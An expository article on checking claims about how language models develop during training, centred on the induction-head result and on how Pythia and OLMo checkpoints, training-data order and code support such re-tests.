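# Checking claims about how language models develop with the open checkpoints and training data of Pythia and OLMo

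## Developmental claims and the original induction-head result

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability research studies what such a network computes internally, mostly in models that have finished training. Some of its claims, though, are about the training itself, such as that a mechanism appears early and suddenly, or that a model's internal representations follow the statistics of its training text. Checking such a claim requires copies of the model saved partway through training and a record of the text it had been trained on by then. Most developers publish neither. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are two families of open models released with both, along with the code that produced them.

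In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that explaining its behaviour should include explaining how training produced it. Their main example of success is the induction head, a small mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in 2021 and followed it through training in 2022. Most later checks start from the claim in the 2022 study.

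### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it receives a batch of token sequences and, at every position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss. Each update is a training step. The number of tokens seen is the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch, so after 10,000 steps with a million tokens per batch, a model has seen 10 billion tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and how the data is shuffled.

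In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer adds to. Components called MLPs work on one position at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions. For the current position *i*, a head computes a query *q_i*, and for each position *j* up to *i* it computes a key *k_j* and a value *v_j*. The dot products *q_i · k_j*, rescaled so that they are positive and sum to one, determine how strongly the head attends to each position. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the vector at position *i*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one set of weights determines where a head reads from and a separate set determines what it copies from there.

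A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing text) that stands for something in the input. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a task. Ablating a component means removing its output, or replacing it with an average, to see what gets worse.

### Four kinds of developmental claim

A developmental claim is a claim about when, in what order or why an internal structure appears or changes during training, whether it persists, or how it depends on the data. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be of little use for another.

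Claims about timing are the easiest to test, by applying one measurement to successive checkpoints and seeing when the result changes. Checking persistence is also important and requires the late checkpoints as well. Biderman and colleagues recall the case of neurons that respond to a single output class, which once looked like a promising way to understand how a network works. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and later work explained them as a leftover from early training, which someone looking only at the finished network would have mistaken for a working part.

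Dependence on data is harder to check, because it requires knowing the data and, ideally, changing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments on synthetic sequences in which transformers learned to use their context only when items came in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead.

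A causal claim attributes an ability to the formation of some structure. As Barez and colleagues explain in their survey, ablating the structure in the finished model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether the ability arose because the structure formed. Testing that requires interfering with the structure's formation. In one study the survey cites, researchers suppressed the attention patterns that track syntax while a model was training, and the grammatical ability that normally follows them appeared later than usual.

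Work of this sort is often called "developmental interpretability", a term with a narrow and a broad use. In the narrow sense, it refers to a research programme that Hoogland and colleagues proposed in 2023. The programme aims to describe training as a series of stages with measurable signatures. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how the geometry of a model's parameter space affects what the model learns. The term is also used broadly for comparing checkpoints to see how internal structures develop, with or without that theory. Barez and colleagues compare the programme with a related one, "interpretability across time", whose adherents care more about predicting and steering what a model will become. The two programmes use most of the same material, since both need the checkpoints.

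### How an induction head works

When a text contains the name "Marta Oliveira" and, some lines later, "Marta" again, a reader expects "Oliveira" next, even if the name is new to them. If each name is one token, a transformer can make the same prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and copies information from there into the current one. The vector at "Oliveira" then also encodes that the preceding token was "Marta".

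The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Marta", its query matches positions whose preceding token was "Marta". The key at "Oliveira" matches because of the previous-token head, so the induction head attends there. It then copies that token, which raises the probability of "Oliveira" as the next word. In the usual notation, given [A][B] ... [A], the head attends to [B] and makes [B] more likely.

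A single layer cannot do this, because the attention that the second "Marta" pays to "Oliveira" can depend only on those two tokens and their positions. No earlier layer has written "preceded by Marta" into the vector at "Oliveira". In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found a cruder form of copying, in which a head raises the probability of an earlier token that could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training. The two-head version doesn't need those statistics and works for any A and any B, even in nonsense text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads they had identified still attended to the right places.

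The 2022 study defined induction heads by that test. An induction head is any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). Real heads meet this definition to varying degrees. Because the definition is behavioural, a head that passes the test need not contain the exact two-step circuit above. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the same researchers saw signs of a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour using stored position information.

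### The 2022 result

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers. The phrase "in-context learning" has two meanings, and much later confusion comes from mixing them. Many researchers use it for few-shot accuracy, or how often a model answers correctly after seeing worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues used it more generally, to mean that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more context to go on. They measured this as the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a context and the loss on the 500th, which they called the in-context learning score, though "token-loss difference" is a plainer name.

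"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models, with one training run for each. Some were small models with one to six layers, either with MLPs or with attention heads alone, and others were full-scale models with 4 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the loss at position 50 minus the loss at position 500 was below 0.15 nats early in training (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50.

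Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster, and this was the only place where the curve departed from its smooth, flattening shape. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss curves, and never showed much of a token-loss difference.

The change also shows in predictions of single words. After the window, models were much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They were worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word's previous occurrence would produce both effects.

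The paper builds its case from six arguments:

1. Induction heads and the jump in the token-loss difference arrive together, across models of many sizes.
2. An architectural change that makes induction heads easier to form moves the jump. In the "smeared key" design, each head blends a position's key with its predecessor's, replacing *k_j* with *σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}*, where training sets *α* and *σ* keeps the blend between 0 and 1. A single layer can then do the work of two. One-layer models with this change show the jump they otherwise lack, and two-layer models show it earlier.
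3. Ablating induction heads in small models shrinks the token-loss difference. In small attention-only models nearly all of it comes from these heads.
4. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that pass the random-token test also do looser matching. One tracks a sentence across English, French and German. Another, given made-up lines with category labels, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.
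5. In small attention-only models the researchers could work out from the weights how induction heads operate, and the mechanism is one that ought to help with later tokens.
6. The measurements look alike from small models to large ones, which suggests that the mechanism is the same.

The smeared-key experiment deserves the most weight for a developmental claim because it is the only one that interferes with the formation of induction heads. It doesn't fully isolate induction, since the change gives every head information about the preceding token, which a model could use for other purposes. Still, the jump moved to where the hypothesis predicted it would.

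### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues were more candid about the limits of their evidence than many who have cited them. They called it preliminary and indirect. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Their more than 50,000 ablations covered only the small models because the computation required grows faster than model size.

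For the full-scale models, the weakest point is time resolution. The researchers saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, for a total of 200 saves. They saved the full-scale models only each time the number of steps doubled, which left 14 or 15 points for the whole run. Step 2,048 falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and for the models whose batch size stayed fixed, the next two saves fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only one of those two is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. If two curves both rise between one save and the next, they will appear to rise at the same time even if one rose first.

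A shared cause is also possible. The model may first learn in this window to make its layers work together, and induction heads may be one of several results. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other results. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative for large models, and their data do not rule it out.

A model may keep changing after the jump even if its token-loss difference stays flat. The difference is near 0.4 at the end of training in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts far better. The larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a context, so comparing token 50 with token 500 subtracts that advantage out. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the jump than for the end of training. Biderman and colleagues note that later studies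 complicate this account of late training, because they find that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize tasks.

The paper's main text places the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but its description of the small models places it at roughly 1 to 3 billion, so a re-test that finds induction heads at 2 billion tokens matches only the second range. The small models' range also overlaps with the warm-up of the learning rate (the size of each update), which rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an odd stretch of text would have reached many of them at the same point. Their agreement on timing is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 34 independent models would be. The researchers saw the same kind of change when they retrained the small models on a corpus containing only books, which makes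 an accident of the data unlikely, but they did not repeat any run with a new seed.

### What a re-test needs

Two outside researchers checked part of this in comments published with the paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found heads that fit it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and tested the proposed mechanism by substituting idealised attention patterns. Replacing the previous-token head's pattern with exact attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would have caused. Replacing the induction head with a simple matching rule prevented about 65%, and a version that also matched pairs of tokens prevented a further 10%.

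These comments confirm that induction heads exist and work roughly as described, but not when they form, which cannot be determined from a finished model. An outsider would have needed copies of the 34 models saved during training to check that, and the paper does not announce a release of those or of the training data. It describes the data only in outline, as filtered web pages, internet books and some smaller sources, with about 10% Python code.

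A proper re-test needs closely spaced checkpoints early in training. In large models the whole change happens 1 to 2% of the way through, so a developer who saved twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would save the first at 5%, after the change was over. Saving a checkpoint each time the amount of training doubles does provide early ones, but the timing of an event can then be known only to within a factor of two.

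Checking a developmental claim requires the training data. For example, testing whether induction heads form in response to repetition in the text requires measuring that repetition. The order of the data is also necessary, because a developmental claim depends on what the model had been trained on by a particular step, such as step 2,000, and a corpus without its order shows only what the model had been trained on by the end.

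Finally, a check needs code that runs, both to retrain a model with one thing changed and to establish what the original measurements were. Written descriptions are less reliable for this. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues corrected their description of prefix matching from attention to tokens "preceded by" the current token to attention to tokens "followed by" it. Read literally, the corrected version describes the wrong token. In [A][B] ... [A], the head should attend to [B], which comes after the first [A]. The worked examples make the intention clear enough, but someone who programmed the score from that sentence alone would measure a different kind of head.

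## Choosing a model suite: what Pythia and OLMo release

EleutherAI built Pythia to supply the checkpoints, ordered training data and code needed to re-test a claim, and prioritized consistency between the models over their performance. Ai2 publishes the same kinds of material for OLMo, but it also wants each generation to compete with other current models, so it keeps changing the training recipe.

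### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced models in eight sizes, with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. All eight were trained on the same data in the same order and with the same batch size, although developers normally use smaller batches for small models. Each model has 154 checkpoints, compared with 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, three of the older public families surveyed in the paper. In November 2023 EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models. According to the project's README (mirrored on ecosyste.ms), alignment researchers had asked for them to study sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features from a model's activations.

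Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Training lasts 143,000 steps, so every model trains on 299.9 billion tokens. There are checkpoints at step 0 (the untrained network), at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced for the first billion tokens, from the first after initialisation at 2.1 million tokens to step 512 at 1.07 billion. After step 1,000, they are 2.1 billion tokens apart. The 2022 induction-head study placed its main change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Only one Pythia checkpoint falls in that range, step 2,000 at 4.2 billion, and its neighbours are at 2.1 and 6.3 billion. A change near 100 million tokens can be located more precisely because it falls between steps 32 and 64, which are only 67 million tokens apart.

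The training text is the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text that comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer. The standard models were not trained on about a tenth of it, so a count over the whole Pile overstates what was in the training data, even for the last checkpoint. EleutherAI publishes the tokenized text in training order, with a script that extracts the batch for any step. It also publishes the training library, GPT-NeoX, and the settings for each model.

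Resuming a training run faithfully from the middle requires the optimiser's running record of past updates as well as the weights. EleutherAI offers that record for download only for the final step and asks researchers to email for the records from earlier steps.

### The deduplicated models

EleutherAI also trained all eight original sizes on a copy of the Pile from which it had removed near-duplicate documents. These models have "deduped" in their names. The smaller corpus has 207 billion tokens, but the models still train for 143,000 steps, so they go through it about one and a half times. The first pass ends at roughly step 98,700 (207 billion divided by the tokens per step). The remaining 44,300 steps, or about 93 billion tokens, repeat data from the first pass.

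In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that boundary to study how a second pass through the data affects a circuit. They found no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. They also found no clear improvement from deduplication, which surprised them because other researchers had reported one.

A difference between a standard model and its deduplicated counterpart at the same step could come from the text they have read, the order they read it in, or, late in training, the deduplicated model's second pass through its corpus. The paper's abstract describes all 16 models as trained on data in the same order, but that can be true only within each set of eight.

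Counts from one set don't apply to the other either. If a pair of names occurs in forty copies of one news story, the standard corpus may contain forty occurrences and the deduplicated one only a few. A count for a late deduplicated checkpoint must also include the repeats of any text the model was trained on twice.

### The April 2023 re-release

The suffix "v0" in a model's name marks the original Pythia runs and is unrelated to deduplication. In those runs, EleutherAI mistakenly used inconsistent settings. It trained the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models for 71,500 steps with batches of 4 million tokens, and the others for 143,000 steps with batches of 2 million. In April 2023 EleutherAI retrained the whole suite with consistent settings and kept the old models available under the v0 names.

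Some checkpoint labels in Pythia v0 are misleading. EleutherAI trained three model sizes with twice the batch size of the others, then renumbered their checkpoints to match. The 1.4B v0 checkpoint labeled "step1000" is therefore really from step 500. By then the model had read as many tokens as the other Pythia models had at step 1,000, but its weights had received half as many updates. If a claim gives the time of a change in tokens, that figure can be compared with the current release without conversion, but a figure in steps may be off by a factor of two. Even after correct conversion, the change may occur at a different time in the current release because the models come from different training runs.

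The model names also changed in January 2023, when EleutherAI began counting the embedding tables, which convert tokens to vectors and back, in each model's size. Training logs for the 160M model still appear under its old name, "125M". At the same time, EleutherAI replaced a model that a typo had made too small. If a re-test disagrees with a result from the first months of 2023, the first thing to check is which release the original result used.

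### OLMo from 2024 to 2026

The first OLMo came out in February 2024. *OLMo* (2024) describes a 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 7B model trained on 2.46 trillion, both with about 4 million tokens per batch. The release page, Ai2's *Open Language Model*, lists the Dolma training corpus and the code that produced it, the training logs, and more than 500 checkpoints per model, one every 1,000 steps. The first checkpoint is from 4 billion tokens into training.

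Even then, the 7B model's learning rate was still warming up. It rose over the first 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, so a circuit that formed in the first few billion tokens formed while the updates were still small. The end of training needs care too, because Ai2's model card lists both a final version, from after the learning rate had fallen to zero, and a checkpoint from just before that. It also lists a "twin" that Ai2 trained for 2 trillion tokens on different hardware.

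OLMoE followed in September 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 MLPs but sends each token through only eight of them, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. *OLMoE* (2024) links to a separate data mix, the code and the logs. The public checkpoints miss the earliest part of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) puts the first at 20 billion tokens and the last at 5.1 trillion.

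With OLMo 2 the shape of training matters more. There are four sizes, 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. The code repository, Ai2's *OLMo*, describes two stages for the first three. Stage 1 uses OLMo-mix-1124, which is mostly web text, for 4 trillion tokens (5 trillion for the 13B model). Stage 2 uses a much smaller amount of selected text called Dolmino-mix-1124. For stage 2, Ai2 started several runs from the same stage 1 checkpoint and gave each a different data order:

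- For the 1B model it made three runs of 50 billion tokens and kept one.
- For the 7B model it made three runs of 50 billion tokens and averaged their weights.
- For the 13B model it made three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, and averaged all four.

The final 7B and 13B models are averages of separate runs, which researchers call "soups", so no training step produced them. For a plot of a circuit's strength over training, the right endpoint is the last checkpoint of one of those runs rather than the final download.

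Ai2 also gives the final step and token count for each model size. Dividing tokens by steps gives a batch size of 2.1 million tokens for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. At the same step, the 7B has therefore been trained on twice as many tokens as the 1B, and the 13B on four times as many.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 (earlier versions were spelled "OLMo") in November 2025, in 7B and 32B sizes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) identifies its corpus as Dolma 3, a 5.9-trillion-token mix of web text and academic writing. Training has three stages: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer contexts. The checkpoint names on Ai2's model card, *olmo 3 1025 7b*, include the stage, as in "stage1-step10000". According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the release includes data, code and intermediate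 checkpoints for every stage.

There is good evidence that these materials are enough to retrain the model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7B model from scratch through the first two stages, using Google's chips and software, and matched the original on held-out measures. The post lists Ai2's team among its contributors, so the retraining did not rely on the files alone. Few academic groups could afford to repeat this check.

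Two releases from 2026 change the architecture. One is Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model from March that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry information about earlier tokens forward in a state of fixed size. Ai2 (2026) reported that it reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the same token count and training compute for it as for Olmo 3 7B, so comparing the two models is a natural way to test whether a finding depends on the architecture.

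Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is Ai2's attempt to bring Pythia up to date. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five model sizes from 275M to 2.7B parameters, all trained with the same recipe, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. Pretraining uses 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size, and two later stages add 100 billion each. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community, adds that the release includes the optimiser's state, so researchers can resume a training run partway through.

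Only one layer in five uses full attention, which complicates circuit research. The 275M model, for example, has two attention layers out of ten. A recurrent layer could do what a previous-token head does, so a search for such heads might find none even in a model that continues repeated patterns well.

The training code repository for the early OLMo models is no longer active and directs readers to a successor, Olmo-core. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) describes Olmo-core's latest version as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

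### Has Ai2 closed the gap at the start?

It has partly done so for OLMo 2. The official 1B model has early checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so the first one after initialisation comes at 21 billion tokens. By that point the induction heads in the 2022 study had long since formed. (The repository promises a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, which doesn't match.)

Ai2 later did a second run to add checkpoints from early in training. This run, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. Because it uses the same batch size as Pythia, its checkpoints match Pythia's token counts from step 1,000 onwards, which makes the two convenient to compare. But it still has no checkpoints between the untrained network and 2.1 billion tokens, where Pythia has ten.

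The second run starts from the same weights as the first, but large training runs are not exactly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly. Both releases contain steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Before joining the early checkpoints to the official ones on a single curve, a researcher should measure the circuit in both versions of those steps to see how much the results differ.

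The 7B model has early checkpoints that are easy to overlook. On the model's discussion page, in *Stage clarifications*, a user called Neelectric pointed out saves at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900, among others. At 4.2 million tokens per step, these come at about 0.6, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6 and 3.8 billion tokens. Four of them are between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so OLMo has more checkpoints in this window than Pythia, which has one there but is the suite people normally recommend for early training. A reply from Ai2 confirmed that the saves belong to stage 1 and said there is no strict rule about intervals.

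Olmo 3 is not useful for studying the first billion tokens of training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms, such as a plural where the sentence needs one, by about 100 million tokens. They could not look for the same onset in Olmo 3 because it has no checkpoints near that point. A step-0 checkpoint provides a baseline from random weights, but it doesn't show what changes before the next checkpoint.

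### The suites side by side

Sizes in the table are in parameters, and everything else is in tokens unless marked otherwise. The spacing for Olmicro is an average, calculated by dividing the 11.3 trillion tokens of all five models by the number of checkpoints.

| Suite | Sizes | Tokens per model | First checkpoint after initialisation | Spacing | Data access | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
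| Pythia | 70M to 12B (eight), plus 14M and 31M | 0.3T | 2.1M | doubling up to 1.07B, then 2.1B | Pile, standard or deduplicated; batches by step | ten for standard models from 14M to 410M, otherwise one |
| OLMo (February 2024) | 1B, 7B | 2T and 2.46T | about 4B | about 4B | Dolma and the code that produced it | one, plus a 7B twin on other hardware |
| OLMoE | 7B, of which 1B active | 5.1T | 20B | about 20B | its own published mix | one |
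| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T to 5T in stage 1 (1B to 13B) | 1B: 21B, or 2.1B in the second run; 7B: 0.6B | 7B: mostly 4.2B; 1B second run: 2.1B | files for both stages | one for stage 1, three for stage 2 (1B to 13B) |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T in pretraining | well after 0.1B | by step number within each stage | Dolma 3 and later mixes | one for pretraining |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 0.6T to 5.3T | 1,000 steps, probably several billion | about 6.6B on average | data for all three stages | one |

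Choosing between Pythia and OLMo means trading detail about early training against resemblance to current models. Pythia covers the first billion tokens of training in more detail than any OLMo release, but its models are old and weak. The largest scores around chance on MMLU, and none can process more than 2,048 tokens at once. OLMo is much closer to current practice in its data, training length and use of several stages, but its early checkpoints are widely spaced and its training history is more complicated. Other open suites with intermediate checkpoints include Amber, Crystal and K2 from the LLM360 project, Stanford's Marin, and Apertus.

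### Dating an early circuit

Pythia is the obvious choice for testing a claim that a certain kind of head forms before a model has read a billion tokens. The 160M or 410M model is a good place to start, because both take little compute to run and EleutherAI has trained each with ten seeds. A researcher would score every checkpoint up to step 512 and then each one from 1,000 to perhaps 10,000. They could then check the second OLMo 2 1B run to see whether a more recent model has the same heads by 2.1 billion tokens, though they couldn't tell when the heads appeared before that.

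A measurement that works on finished models can fail on very early checkpoints. Xu found that attention values in the nearly untrained Pythia 1B were too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the ratios in the score undefined. Xu switched to 32-bit numbers for that model. Calculating token counts from step numbers is also safer than copying them. Xu's list of checkpoints puts step 64 of Pythia 1B at 67 million tokens, but 64 steps of 2.1 million tokens make 134 million.

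The date should be an interval, from the last checkpoint without the circuit to the first one with it. Xu dates induction heads in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, but that is the model's first public checkpoint, so we know only that the heads had formed by then. Skipping available checkpoints can also make the date imprecise. For Pythia 1B, Xu uses no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, which leaves out the entire window from the 2022 study.

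It helps to report steps as well as tokens. After 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia and OLMo 2 1B have trained for 1,000 steps, OLMo 2 7B for about 500 and OLMo 2 13B for about 250. If a circuit's formation depends more on the number of steps than on the number of tokens, the circuit will seem to form later in the larger models on a plot against tokens alone.

### Counting facts over trillions of tokens

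The missing early checkpoints hardly matter for a claim about how many times a fact must appear in training before a model can recall it, because those counts grow over the whole run. Pythia is a poor fit for such a claim because it is trained on only 300 billion tokens and scores around chance on a knowledge test, which leaves a researcher few facts to follow. OLMo 2 7B is trained on about 13 times as many tokens in stage 1, and Olmo 3 on about 20 times as many.

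OLMo 2 7B is probably the better starting point of the two, because its training stages are easy to separate. Stage 1 provides over 900 checkpoints, with a few gaps, from training on one broad mix of text. Stage 2 switches to selected text, so a jump in recall there may come from the change in text rather than from repetition. The three stage 2 runs provide a small control because they start from the same weights and train on the selected text in different orders. If only one of them can recall a fact, the order is probably part of the reason.

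The averaged 13B model has no single correct count, because one of the four models combined in it was trained on three times as much stage 2 text as each of the others, and averaging their weights does not average their training text in any clear sense.

Just joining the downloaded pieces of the deduplicated Pile takes over a day, according to the README at ecosyste.ms, and OLMo 2 7B was trained on 19 times as much text. It therefore makes sense to get the counting code working on Pythia first, where a researcher can check it against individual batches, before moving to OLMo.

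*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is a good example of choosing models and checkpoints to study a slow process. It examined the order in which skills emerge, using OLMo 2 in three sizes, Olmo 3 7B, two LLM360 models and three Pythia models. It left out Pythia models below 410M because they performed too poorly. It took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing works for skills that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens but is too coarse for studying how induction heads form.

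### Comparing model sizes

Pythia is the strongest option for comparing model sizes, because by any given step all the standard models have trained on exactly the same text. If a circuit forms at step 1,000 in one size and step 4,000 in another, a difference in training data cannot be the reason.

The Pythia models differ in more than size, however. The peak learning rate is about eight times as high in the 70M model as in the 12B model. The number of attention heads does not rise steadily with size. Pythia 160M has 144, the 410M model has 384, and the 1B model has only 128, each four times as wide as a head in the 410M model. This makes the share of heads that pass an induction test hard to compare across these models. EleutherAI also trained the 1B model in a different 16-bit number format from the rest, because it could not fix a loss spike that the usual format caused. If a trend across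 sizes has a kink at 1B, the cause may be one of these differences rather than size.

The sizes in the smallest models' names are misleading because most of the parameters are in the embedding tables. Pythia 70M has only 19 million parameters outside them, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses.

According to PyTorchKR, Olmicro pretrains each model on 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, so larger models train on more tokens. Pythia instead trains every model on the same 300 billion tokens. Its 70M model therefore gets nearly 16,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, about 600 times as many as the 12B model, which gets 26.

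The final Olmicro models differ in both size and amount of training text, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing them at equal token counts is better, but the models are then at different stages of training. At 423 billion tokens, the 275M model has finished pretraining and its learning rate has dropped to zero, while the 2.7B model is 8% of the way through. Pythia is still the better suite for studying how larger models differ when trained on the same text. Olmicro is more useful for studying how models differ when the larger ones also get proportionally more training.

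## Reconstructing the training data and verifying the checkpoints

To find out what data a model had been trained on before a circuit formed, a researcher has to match each checkpoint with the batches that came before it. The step number is the only link between the two. If it is wrong, or if a file is mislabeled, the analysis will still run and produce a plausible curve.

### Reading out Pythia's batches

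EleutherAI keeps Pythia's weights and data on Hugging Face, a hosting site where every repository has a history of versions. A name such as "main" or "step3000" points to one version, but the owner can later point it to another. A commit hash is a long code that always identifies the same version, so anyone re-testing a claim should record the hash of every checkpoint and dataset they use.

According to the README at ecosyste.ms, "main" and "step143000" are exactly the same checkpoint for every Pythia model. A personal page about the suite's files, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that the two names lead to different commits in the deduplicated 70M repository. One weight file is identical in both commits, but the copy in a second format differs, possibly because of a harmless conversion. EleutherAI's published benchmark results for this model give only the branch name,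 so it's uncertain which version they describe.

With the versions fixed, the next step is to download the tokenized text, which EleutherAI publishes in two forms. One is for retraining, and the training library shuffles it while reading. The other is "preshuffled" and is for looking up batches. Reading the retraining files from start to finish gives the same text in a different order from the one used in training. Tokenizing the Pile again may also change the order.

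Both forms come in pieces, 83 for the deduplicated retraining files and 21 for the preshuffled standard ones, and a script joins them. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether a download is intact, but not whether a particular model trained on it. The README calls the script that checks the pieces optional, but it is worth running because a few missing bytes would shift every sequence after them. The README also gives the correct checksum for the joined deduplicated file.

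EleutherAI's batch viewer then takes a first and last step and writes out the sequences between them as rows of token numbers. Each row has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model's context, because each of the 2,048 positions needs a next token to predict. A thousand steps should give 1,024,000 rows. Since the first batch is number 0, the checkpoint at step 1,000 has been trained on batches 0 to 999, and batch 1,000 is the first it has not been trained on.

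Decoding a few rows back into text is a good test of the tokenizer. According to the README, people sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer files, for reasons EleutherAI could not find.

These batches apply only to the original runs. Models with other seeds were trained on the text in other orders. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collects those models and includes a separate dataset with the training data information for each seed.

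### OLMo's equivalent

For the first OLMo models, Ai2 stores the text and its order separately. The training configuration lists the files of tokenized text, and a data-order file lists sequence numbers in the order they were used in training. With *B* sequences per batch, batch *t* consists of entries *tB* to *(t + 1)B − 1* in the order file. Ai2's code repository has a short script that looks up the sequences in a given batch.

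An order file covers one pass through the data in one run. The original OLMo 7B model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from a sample of about 2 trillion, so reconstructing the last part of its training requires a second file. For stage 2 of OLMo 2, a researcher needs the order file from the run that produced the checkpoint.

### Storage, time and legal availability

Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token fits in two bytes. The standard training text therefore takes up at least 600 GB and the deduplicated text about 414 GB. Joining the pieces, which takes over a day, temporarily requires about twice that space because the script writes a new file, but it needs no more than 5 GB of memory. OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which requires more than two bytes per token. At four bytes each, the 4 trillion tokens of stage 1 take up 16 TB.

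Many questions can be answered with a sample of the training data. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied how well Pythia models remember text from different points in training. They drew 10 batches from every 1,000 and 10 sequences from each batch, 14,300 sequences in all, and published the sample.

The checkpoint weights can take up more space than the training text. Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, put 143 checkpoints of the 70M model at about 24 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. All 154 checkpoints of the 12B model would take about 3.7 TB. To avoid loading whole models, Nicolini and colleagues read only the layer they were studying.

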